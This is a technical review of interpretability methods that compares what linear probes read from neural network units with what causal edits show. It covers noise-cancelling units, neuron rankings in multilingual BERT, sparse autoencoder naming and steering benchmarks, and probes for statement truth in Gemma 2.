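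Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text shows whether an edit has damaged the model in general. The experimenter should also check which words gained probability. Suppose an edit meant to make a subject plural lowers the probability of "is" from 90% to 5% and raises that of "are" from 5% to 10%. A test that compares only these two forms, as Canby and colleagues' did, would count this as a complete success, even though the edit mostly disrupted the prediction by moving 80 percentage points to other words.

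## When reading units and changing them give different answers

A probe and an edit can disagree about the same unit in either direction. A probe may give a large weight to a unit that has no effect on the network's output. Ablating a unit may ruin the output even though that unit, on its own, carries no information about the feature. Both results can occur in a correctly run experiment, even when the code has only two units.

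### Why a probe's weights don't locate a feature

Let s be a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be normally distributed noise with variance 4, and let the code be

u₁ = s + n, u₂ = n.

This is the code from the INLP example with stronger noise. If we guess s from the sign of u₁, we are right 69% of the time, while u₂ alone gives 50%, which is chance. u₂ is pure noise, but it is the same noise that is added to s in u₁, so a linear probe on both units can compute u₁ − u₂ = s and is always right. The probe's weights are (1, −1), so anyone who ranks units by the size of their weights would wrongly conclude that both units carry s equally.

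Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned neuroscientists that a linear model can give weight to a channel that contains none of the signal. For example, one channel might record a brain signal plus the heartbeat while another records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might then remove the wrong tissue. The noise channel can even get the larger weight. In one of their examples, two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and both average zero in channel 2, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels is correlated. They conclude that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

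Their remedy converts the weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

a = Σw / Var(w·z),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the code z. In our example, u₁ has variance 5, u₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. So

Σw = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The probe's output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). Each entry is the average change in a unit when the probe's output rises by 1, so on average u₁ rises by 1 and u₂ doesn't change.

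For two classes, the pattern can be just the difference between the class means, which we can compute without training a probe. In linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, the weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Multiplying by Σ leaves μ₊ − μ₋ and, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes, completely removes the influence of noise-cancelling units.

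If a feature depends on whether two units have the same sign, as in the squares and hearts example, the pattern misses both units because neither covaries with the feature. The pattern also gives no information about later layers. Neuroscientists still use the conversion, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite the same argument for taking an SAE unit's decoder weights, not its encoder weights, as the direction it represents.

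Statisticians call a variable like u₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease.

### How the effect of an edit depends on the next layer

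The probe's results depend only on the code, but the effect of an edit also depends on what the network does with the code. Suppose one network outputs u₁ − u₂ and another outputs u₁, and we count how often the sign of the output matches s.

| Edit | Output u₁ − u₂ | Output u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 69% |
| Set u₂ to zero | 69% | 69% |
| Copy u₂ from a random other input | 64% | 69% |
| Set u₁ to zero | 50% | 50% |

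Every probe gives the same results on both networks, since their codes are identical. But setting u₂ to zero lowers accuracy by 31 percentage points in one network and has no effect on accuracy in the other. In the network that loses accuracy, u₂ is necessary even though it carries no information about s. A large ablation effect is therefore not enough to show that a unit carries the feature. The same thing happens with inputs to a classifier. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that shuffling a suppressor's values lowers accuracy, so methods that score inputs this way assign it importance, while the activation pattern assigns it none.

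Shifting the code by the difference between class means gives a different result. The shift from s = −1 to s = +1 adds 2 to u₁ and leaves u₂ unchanged, because u₂ has the same mean in both classes. In the network that outputs u₁ − u₂, this changes the output from −1 to +1 every time. In the other network, it raises the share of positive outputs from 31% to 69%. Ablation tests whether the network depends on a unit for any reason, including noise cancellation, while a class-mean shift tests whether the output follows the feature when we change it in that unit.

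### Ranking the neurons of multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared reading and editing on the same neurons. They studied multilingual BERT, which represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, and asked which neurons encode grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers (2, 7 and 12) gave 156 configurations, since not every language has every attribute. For each one they ranked the neurons in three ways:

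- **Linear** trains a linear probe and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights.
- **Gaussian** fits a bell-shaped distribution to the codes of each class, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier.
- **Probeless** averages the codes of the words with each value of the attribute and ranks the neurons by how far these averages differ.

With two classes, Probeless ranks neurons by the size of their entries in the activation pattern of linear discriminant analysis. In our two-unit example, Linear would rank u₁ and u₂ equally, while Probeless would rank u₂ below u₁.

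Researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a probe on its top neurons, using the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. This does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov therefore tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe on each of the three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order.

In almost half of the configurations, every proper ranking did better than random and every reversed one did worse, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In other configurations, the Gaussian probe failed because the neurons' values didn't follow bell curves, and the linear probe did better even with random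 or reversed rankings.

The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe, especially with few neurons, but its lower selectivity suggests that it memorised more words. Its ranking also worked well for small sets of neurons, where the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. With larger sets, the linear probe did better with its own ranking. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

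Antverg and Belinkov edited the top neurons, let the remaining layers run and looked at the word BERT predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, where software could analyse the predicted words. An edit succeeds if the prediction is the same word with a different value of the attribute. When the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" doesn't.

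They edited the chosen neurons in two ways. The first, ablation, set them to zero. The second, which they call translation, shifted each neuron by the difference between its class means, scaled by a multiplier that fell from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron towards 0 further down the ranking.

Ablation revealed very little. Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero usually left the predictions unchanged, as did zeroing 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. Once errors appeared, the new words were mostly common ones such as "and" or "if". The rankings did not differ clearly, and in some configurations the reversed ranking worked better.

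Translation worked much better than ablation. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions, and 37% of predictions had the intended error, the right word in the wrong gender. Ablating the same neurons caused errors in 1% of predictions and the intended error in 0%. An experimenter who tried only ablation would have concluded that BERT doesn't use these neurons for gender.

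As translation shifted more neurons, the share of intended errors rose and then levelled off. The table averages that share over 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer. XLM-R is another multilingual model, and the last row covers separate models for English, Spanish and French.

| Model | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21% | 16% | 25% |
| XLM-R | 20% | 9% | 20% |
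| Single-language models | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The Gaussian ranking, which had done well under probing, had the lowest average in every row. In multilingual BERT, it was last or tied for last in 22 of the 24 combinations, and Probeless was first in 19. Probeless also usually needed fewer neurons. For English tense, it levelled off after 30, while Linear took 50 or 60. Outside multilingual BERT, Probeless's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov call Probeless superior in most of the single-language experiments, but a poor result for French tense lowers its average to Linear's.

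They attribute the Gaussian method's reversal mainly to the probe. A probe that memorises words can be accurate with mediocre neurons, and an edit removes that ability. The two-unit example suggests a further reason. Suppose a greedy method has already chosen u₁ and can add either u₂ or a third unit, equal to s plus independent noise of variance 4. Adding u₂ raises accuracy to 100%, while adding the third unit raises it only to 76%, so the method chooses u₂. But a class-mean shift does not change u₂, so choosing it contributes nothing to this edit.

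Part of Probeless's advantage is also built into the experiment. For an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the distance the edit will move them, and the edit gives the largest multipliers to the highest ranks, so no other choice of 50 neurons can produce a larger edit. Probeless caused more unintended errors than the other rankings, as we would expect from larger edits. Scaling all the edits to the same length would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of neurons.

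The multiplier of 8 is another reason for caution. A multiplier of 1 would move the average code from one class mean to the other, so the edit moved the top neurons far beyond the target mean. Smaller multipliers produced fewer intended errors. The results show that these neurons can control gender when pushed hard, but they are weaker evidence about what the neurons do at their normal values.

### Earlier results from image networks

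Researchers had found a similar mismatch in image classifiers. Some units in these networks respond strongly to a single class, such as one kind of animal, and people had often taken them to be important for recognising it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by measuring each unit's class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

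where μ_max is the unit's average value for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much removing it damaged the network. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing less selective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which doesn't penalise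 a unit for responding to several classes, gave similar results.

The correlations may be low partly because of how damage is measured. If a unit matters for only one of ten equally common classes, removing it can harm classification of at most about a tenth of the test images, whereas removing a unit that helps a little with every class affects all of them. Measuring damage separately for the unit's preferred class would more fairly test whether the network uses the unit to recognise that class.

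Redundancy among units may be another reason the answers differ. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a follow-up experiment in which removing units one at a time gave the same result as before, but removing many together suggested that selectivity helps. They also note that ablating a trained network can't show whether selective units were needed for learning, because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains, the rest of the network was trained with those units present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity, so they could compare networks trained with more or less of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units matter for learning in the first passes through the training data, which an ablation after training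 would miss.

The agreement was much better in an image generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *GAN Dissection*. These networks turn a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. A unit here is a channel, a grid of values that covers the picture. To read a unit, they enlarged its grid to the size of the picture, marked where its value exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area where a separate model recognised an object. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If a unit marks 40 pixels, trees cover 50 and the two share 30, the score is 30/60 = 0.5. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

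"GAN Dissection" tested whether a set of units causes an object to appear by switching the units off (setting them to zero) or on (setting them to a constant typical of the object). The average causal effect is the amount of the object in the picture with the units on, minus the amount with them off, divided by the amount normally present. In pictures of churches, switching off larger sets of tree units removed more trees but left the buildings, so reading the units and changing them gave largely the same answer. The paper still chose the sets by their measured effect, because a unit can match an object without causing it and most objects depended on several units.

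Reading units and changing them are more likely to give the same answer in a generator than in a classifier. Bau and colleagues read features of the generator's output, which the later layers compute entirely from the code. A classifier's code can contain many details of the input that don't affect its answer. The generator's units also have positions in the picture, so a unit matches a feature only if it is active in the right place as well as in the right pictures.

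### Chameleon and BAGEL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found similar probe results but different editing results in two models that handle both text and images. They asked whether training on images changes how such a model reasons about space from text alone. One task, navigate, is to determine whether a described series of steps leads back to the start. The control task is to evaluate a logical expression made of "true", "false", "and" and "or".

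Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's average representation of images from its average representation of text and removed the resulting direction from the codes, as in the erasure methods described earlier. They measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on the spatial task minus the loss on the control task. In Chameleon, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigate, the spatial task, and rose by 5.6 on the logical expressions, the control task, so the selectivity was 33.2 points. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding images and generating them, so they computed a direction for each. The table shows the one for understanding.

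| Test | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code: which of the two tasks? | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Whole code: is the endpoint ahead of the start or behind it? | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Removed direction only: which task? | 100% | 72.9% |
| Spatial loss minus control loss after the edit | 33.2 points | −7.3 points |

Probes that take the whole code as input do about equally well on both models, but the edit selectively harms performance on the spatial task only in Chameleon. BAGEL's change of −7.3 points is within the range produced by random directions.

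The two task-recognition rows provide little evidence about spatial reasoning, because a probe can distinguish the tasks by their vocabulary. In Chameleon, even random directions did almost as well as the removed one. The endpoint probe is a better test because it uses only navigate questions, where always guessing the more common answer would score 67%. But the direction that Zhang and colleagues removed separates text from images, and in most models it predicted the endpoint poorly. Removing it therefore doesn't test whether either model uses the endpoint information that the probe found.

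BAGEL's edit was also weaker, removing 30% of the direction, while Chameleon's removed all of it. Removing 50% in BAGEL had no selective effect either. Removing 16 directions from BAGEL's understanding path lowered accuracy more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7 points). In the generation path, removing half of a single direction had a selective effect of 16.8 points. So spatial reasoning in BAGEL depends on something related to images, and the null result applies only to the understanding path and the edits tried there.

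The result for Chameleon has good controls. None of 101 random directions matched the edit's effect, and random edits scaled to the same size had no selective effect on average. It is less clear what the edit removed. Navigate has yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost all spatial information and guessed would score around 50%. Chameleon scored only 41% to 47% before the edit, depending on the run, and much less afterwards. Losing spatial information would not by itself push the score further below 50%, so some of the fall must come from unusable or systematically wrong answers.

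Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, where removing the direction had a far larger effect than removing any of 100 random ones. A probe restricted to that direction distinguished the two tasks only 54% of the time, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%.

Their most striking case is Emu3. A probe predicted the endpoint with 90.4% accuracy, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the navigate questions correctly. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. I find this less convincing than the other results, because the probe did best at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the steps. The endpoint may be predictable from the wording alone, for example if "backward" occurs more often than "forward". A probe trained on word counts would test this.

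### Sorting disagreements by cause

A probe and an edit may disagree because they concern different features, which is worth checking before looking for a cause inside the network. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a website's IP address or domain name from a record in the prompt. They ranked attention-head neurons by how much ablating each one lowered the probability of the correct answer, and separately by how much information its value gave about the type of prompt. Only one model had the same top neuron in both rankings. In three others, the top neurons differed but belonged to the same head.

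But the information ranking measured how well a neuron distinguishes these questions from arithmetic questions with no record in the prompt. A neuron could do that without helping to copy the address. Comparing only the top neurons also makes disagreement likely when several have nearly equal scores. Ranking all the neurons by both methods for the same feature, then correlating the two rankings, would be more informative.

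If the disagreement remains, the causes below are the main ones to consider.

| Result | Possible cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe gives a unit a large weight, but the unit alone predicts nothing | It cancels noise | Compute the activation pattern, then patch the unit from inputs of the same and the opposite class |
| The unit predicts the feature, but ablating it changes little | Other units hold copies | Ablate the unit together with the others that predict the feature |
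| The unit predicts the feature, but no edit to it changes the output | Later layers don't read it | Patch the whole code at that place from an input with a different value of the feature |
| The edit changes little, but patching the whole code changes the output | The edit is too weak or in the wrong direction | Probe the edited code, then vary the edit's strength and direction |
| The edit changes the output, but not in the matching way | The edit does general damage | Compare it with random edits of the same length and inspect the new outputs |

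**Noise-cancelling units.** The patching test distinguishes a unit that carries the feature from one that only cancels noise. In the network that outputs u₁ − u₂, if we replace u₂ with its value for another input, the output has the right sign 64% of the time, whether the two inputs have the same s or opposite s. If we replace u₁ instead, the output has the right sign 64% of the time when the inputs have the same s, but only 36% when they have opposite s. Both replacements add the same amount of noise, so the difference between 64% and 36% comes from the feature.

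**Copies.** Suppose two units both equal s and the network outputs their sum. Setting either one to zero reduces the output from 2s to s, which has the same sign, so accuracy stays at 100%. Setting both to zero, a joint ablation, reduces the output to zero. Measuring the output's size as well as its sign would reveal each unit's contribution. To look for copies, one can train a probe on the code without the chosen unit. If the probe is still accurate, the feature is available elsewhere in the code, but the network may not use it there, so only a joint ablation can show whether it does. Kadir and colleagues suggest that redundancy may explain their conflicting rankings and propose joint ablations as the next step.

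Joint ablation needs the same control as amnesic probing, a comparison with random groups of the same size.

Replacing a token's whole code with its code from another input tests whether later layers use a feature from that token, without having to choose which unit or direction to edit. The two inputs should differ in the feature and as little else as possible, and the network should give different answers to them. If the patch leaves the answer unchanged, either later layers don't use the feature from that token or other tokens supply it too. Patching more tokens together distinguishes these cases. Patching every token at a layer is uninformative in an ordinary transformer, because everything above that layer then runs exactly as it would for the other input.

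If the whole-code patch changes the answer, later layers use something in the code that differs between the inputs, but not necessarily the unit the probe found. If patching everything except that unit changes the answer just as much, the network doesn't need the unit for this change.

An edit can fail because it changes the feature too little, and the completeness score of Canby and colleagues measures this. Ablation in multilingual BERT was probably too weak, since a much larger translation of the same neurons did change the predicted gender. An edit can also fail because it uses the wrong direction. In the 30-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, Zhang and colleagues first computed the direction between text and images from the model's table of word and image tokens. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. They then recomputed the direction from the codes the model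 produces when processing real images and text together. Removing this new direction from the middle layers lowered accuracy on navigate by 33.6 points and on the logical expressions by only 0.4.

A larger edit is more likely to change the feature, but also more likely to disturb everything else, so the experimenter should plot both effects against the size of the edit. In Antverg and Belinkov's translation experiments, intended and unintended errors both increased at first. Beyond a certain number of neurons, total errors kept rising but intended errors did not, so editing more neurons only did damage. In the extreme case of ablation, when they set 600 to 700 of the 768 neurons to zero, BERT made many errors, but most of its predictions were meaningless punctuation.

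## Testing the units of a sparse autoencoder

Training doesn't attach meanings to the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. An SAE for a single layer can have 16,000 units or more, so they usually have a language model name each unit by describing the texts that activate it. These names describe when a unit is active but may not predict what happens when someone changes it, and much of the dispute over SAEs is about how often they do.

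### Naming a unit from the texts that activate it

To name a unit, a program runs a large collection of text through the model and the SAE and gathers the passages where the unit is most active. A second language model then describes what these passages have in common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures interpretability with a test of these descriptions from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The second model uses its description to predict which new passages activate the unit, and the score is the share of correct predictions. As with a probe's accuracy, this score has to be compared with the score from giving the same answer for every passage.

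A good score doesn't guarantee that the name fits other kinds of text. Suppose a unit responds to baseball scores and to chemical formulas. A collection of sports news would suggest the name "baseball", and new passages from the same collection would confirm it. Jørgensen and Hansen point to a real case. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the data set they examined it on, possibly because the neuron responded to several unrelated things. They called this an interpretability illusion. The remedy is to test the name on a different collection from the one that suggested it.

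Jørgensen and Hansen name units without a language model. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each unit they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. They then score the match between unit and tag by

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + w·FP + FN),

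where TP counts the tagged posts that the unit picks out, FP the untagged posts it picks out, and FN the tagged posts it misses. The ordinary F1 score has w = 1. Theirs adjusts w to give the score the unit would get if one post in a thousand had the tag, which makes rare and common tags comparable. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. If 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag and the unit picks out 60 of them plus 10 others, the ordinary score is 120/170 = 0.71 and the adjusted score is 120/261 = 0.46. The heavy penalty on false alarms favours a high threshold, so a passing mention of baseball doesn't count.

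### What the encoder and decoder weights do

Each SAE unit has two vectors of weights. The encoder weights w determine when the unit is active, and the decoder weights d determine what an active unit adds to the reconstruction:

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), D(z) = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where h is the model's activation vector and σ sets low values to zero. The two vectors can point in different directions, just as the best probe for a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the code. The texts that activate a unit are evidence about w only. To test d, the experimenter has to change the unit and run the rest of the model.

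To set unit f to a chosen value α, Jørgensen and Hansen first compute what the SAE fails to reconstruct, e = h − D(z). They then replace z_f with α, decode the edited code z′ and add the error back:

h′ = D(z′) + e = h + (α − z_f)d_f.

The second form follows because the decoder is linear, so everything except unit f cancels. If the unit's value is 3 and α is 50, the edit adds 47 times d_f. Setting α to zero is an ablation. For steering, they tried values from 100 to 575, which are large enough that the edited codes may be off-distribution.

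Without the error term, the edit would also replace the activation with its imperfect reconstruction. In the SAE that *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies, the squared reconstruction error was 21% of the squared activation, so the reconstruction was off by about 46% of the activation's length. Ablating one group of 16 units removed only 5.7% of the length, so without the error term the accidental change would have been eight times as large as the intended one. The other solution is to run the model on the reconstruction both with and without the edit, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does. The error then affects both runs, but neither run is the original model.

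### Detection and steering on AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE units with other ways of detecting and producing a concept. They tested two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. For each layer, they used 500 unit names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE units, as concepts. For detection, each method had to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero.

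| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
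| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing each unit with labelled texts instead of by its name raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the names of many units must have poorly described when they are active. The units chosen with labelled texts were no better at steering, however. The contrast was greater for the linear probe, which was nearly the best method for detection and nearly the worst for steering. A classifier that only counts words detected the concepts as well as the chosen SAE units did, so a method can score high on detection in these texts using little more than vocabulary.

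Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results are partly due to the units' names. Neuronpedia's automatic names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and a unit can't score well if its name leads the judge to look for the wrong thing.

### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering to the choice of units. They first list words for each unit using the logit lens, a shortcut that multiplies the unit's normalised decoder weights by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into logits. The 20 words with the highest results are the ones the unit would promote if no later layer changed its effect. Arad and colleagues then compute two scores.

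- **Input score.** Take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the unit, and find the word in each on which it is most active. The score is the share of these words that are on the list.
- **Output score.** Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the unit by ten times the largest activation in the code. Find the word on the list that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability p and the vocabulary has V words, compute (1 − r/V)p, and subtract the same quantity without the edit.

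Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so even a rank of 1,000 multiplies the probability by 0.996. In practice, the output score is therefore the gain in probability of one word.

A unit's input and output scores can differ. The list for one unit in layer 8 consists of forms of "primary", and the unit is active on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A unit in layer 22 has forms of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate amplification produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and strong amplification produced only "hair".

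They scored 100 random units from every layer of both sizes of Gemma 2. In the first half of the layers, units tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few units scored high on both. When one did, steering with it often produced a word that commonly follows the word it detects, such as "lenses" for a unit that detects "contact".

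Units in the middle layers may affect the output even if they score low, because both scores depend on a list of words that doesn't account for the later layers. A unit that acts through those layers could change the output a great deal without promoting any word on its list.

Filtering out units with low output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a unit's list appeared in each generated text. When they kept only units with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size brought no significant gain. This test is close to circular, because the output score already measures whether the edit promotes a word on the list.

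AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the named concept. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2, the average steering score was 0.293 for all units and 0.546 for those with an output score of at least 0.1, an increase by a factor of 1.9. At layer 31, the same filter raised the average from 0.387 to 0.470. The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe compares 0.546 with the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported for layer 20, not with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered score of 0.293.

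The filtered average also appears to cover only the concepts whose units passed the filter, whereas the averages for LoRA (0.602 at that layer) and ReFT-r1 (0.630) cover all 500. So the output score is a good way to find units that steer, but the result doesn't show that an SAE has such a unit for every concept.

### Supervised names and groups of units

Jørgensen and Hansen present their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They removed rare tags and units with an output score below 0.001, then used the 50 best remaining matches between units and tags to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the steered answers scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but prompting still did better.

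Prompting also scored higher with the new names than with Neuronpedia's, so part of the improvement may come from concepts that are easier to write about. Easier concepts can't explain all of it, because they would have helped both methods, yet the SAE units nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for presence of the concept alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that leaving the output score out of the selection made only a modest difference. A good match between a unit's activity and a tag was therefore often enough to find a unit that steers. This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing units by labelled texts didn't help. The results may differ because AxBench needed a unit for every concept on its list, including concepts that no unit matched well, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Part of their own explanation is that AxBench used one steering strength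 for all units, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

Both studies steer with one unit at a time, but an SAE may divide a concept among several similar units. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with groups of units. The usual method ranks units by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples and takes the top 100 or so. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50, added 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these groups steered better than the top 100. The researchers suggest that the ranking leaves out units that are less active on the examples but have decoder weights similar to those of high-ranked units. Adding such neighbours usually helped a little. For one ranking method on Gemma 2, it raised the success rate at avoiding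 toxic text from 71% to 75%.

Their comparison with simpler directions is more favourable to SAEs than AxBench was, but the advantage depends on the task and on how one picks the units. When they steered the sentiment of Llama 2's text, using the difference between class means succeeded 45% of the time and using a probe's direction 48%. Groups of SAE units, before any neighbours were added, succeeded 45% to 66% of the time, depending on the ranking method. On a task where Gemma 2 had to handle conflicting knowledge, the class means reached 60% and the SAE groups 58% to 60%.

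### Interpretability scores and steering

If names were a good guide to steering, SAEs with more interpretable units should steer better. Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They took each SAE's interpretability score from the SAEBench test and its steering score from the AxBench procedure, using 100 units per SAE. They then compared the SAEs in pairs with Kendall's rank correlation, which without ties is

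τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order)/(all pairs).

The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 units active at once, and no different from zero among those with 520 or 820. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between sparser and denser SAEs, although they didn't measure this correlation. These results are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable units within one SAE are better for steering.

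Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to select units that requires no names or word lists. They amplify a unit and record the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log p,

where the sum runs over the k most probable next words. Units that change C most in either direction are the candidates. They interpret a lower C as higher confidence, but this can be the wrong way round. If the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.01, the model becomes almost certain and C for k = 2 rises from 0.69 to 2.31. The selection isn't affected, because it ignores the sign.

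Their units averaged 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 on the three models, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for units chosen by output score. These are improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, all smaller than the average improvement of 52.52% reported in the paper's abstract.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected units, but the correlation they report (−0.069) is between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from the selection. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40, the more interpretable SAE has the smaller percentage gain (100% against 200%) but steers better both before and after. To support their conclusion, they would need to correlate interpretability with the steering scores of the selected units.

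### Units aligned with a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues compared reading and editing on the same SAE units. They told the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer wrongly when asked whether factual statements were true, and took a probe direction w from layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 units of an SAE at that layer in two ways: by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and by the sensitivity of the model's answer to the unit, which is the average size of the gradient of

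M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to zᵢ. The top 100 units of the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give 0.6, so the rankings are related, but each consists mostly of units that the other ranks lower.

Ablating units that were on both top lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 units and 27% with 54. Ablating units that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random units changed 1%. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the edits hadn't simply broken the model. The gap between the shared and probe-only units was smaller when the units were ranked on one half of the statements and ablated on the other half, with 12% of answers changed for the shared units and 8.5% for the probe-only units.

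A further comparison used 16 units per group and five random seeds.

| Units ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The units most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as the shared units did, but changed the model's answers half as often. Ranking units by gradient alone worked no better. A gradient gives the effect of a small change, while ablation removes a unit's whole value, so ablating a barely active unit has little effect even if its gradient is large.

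Tiwari and colleagues chose the units in the first row of the table by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on how active each unit is as well as on its alignment with the probe. Intervening on them changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction did (18.1%). The probe could therefore identify units that the model uses, provided the ranking took their activity into account.

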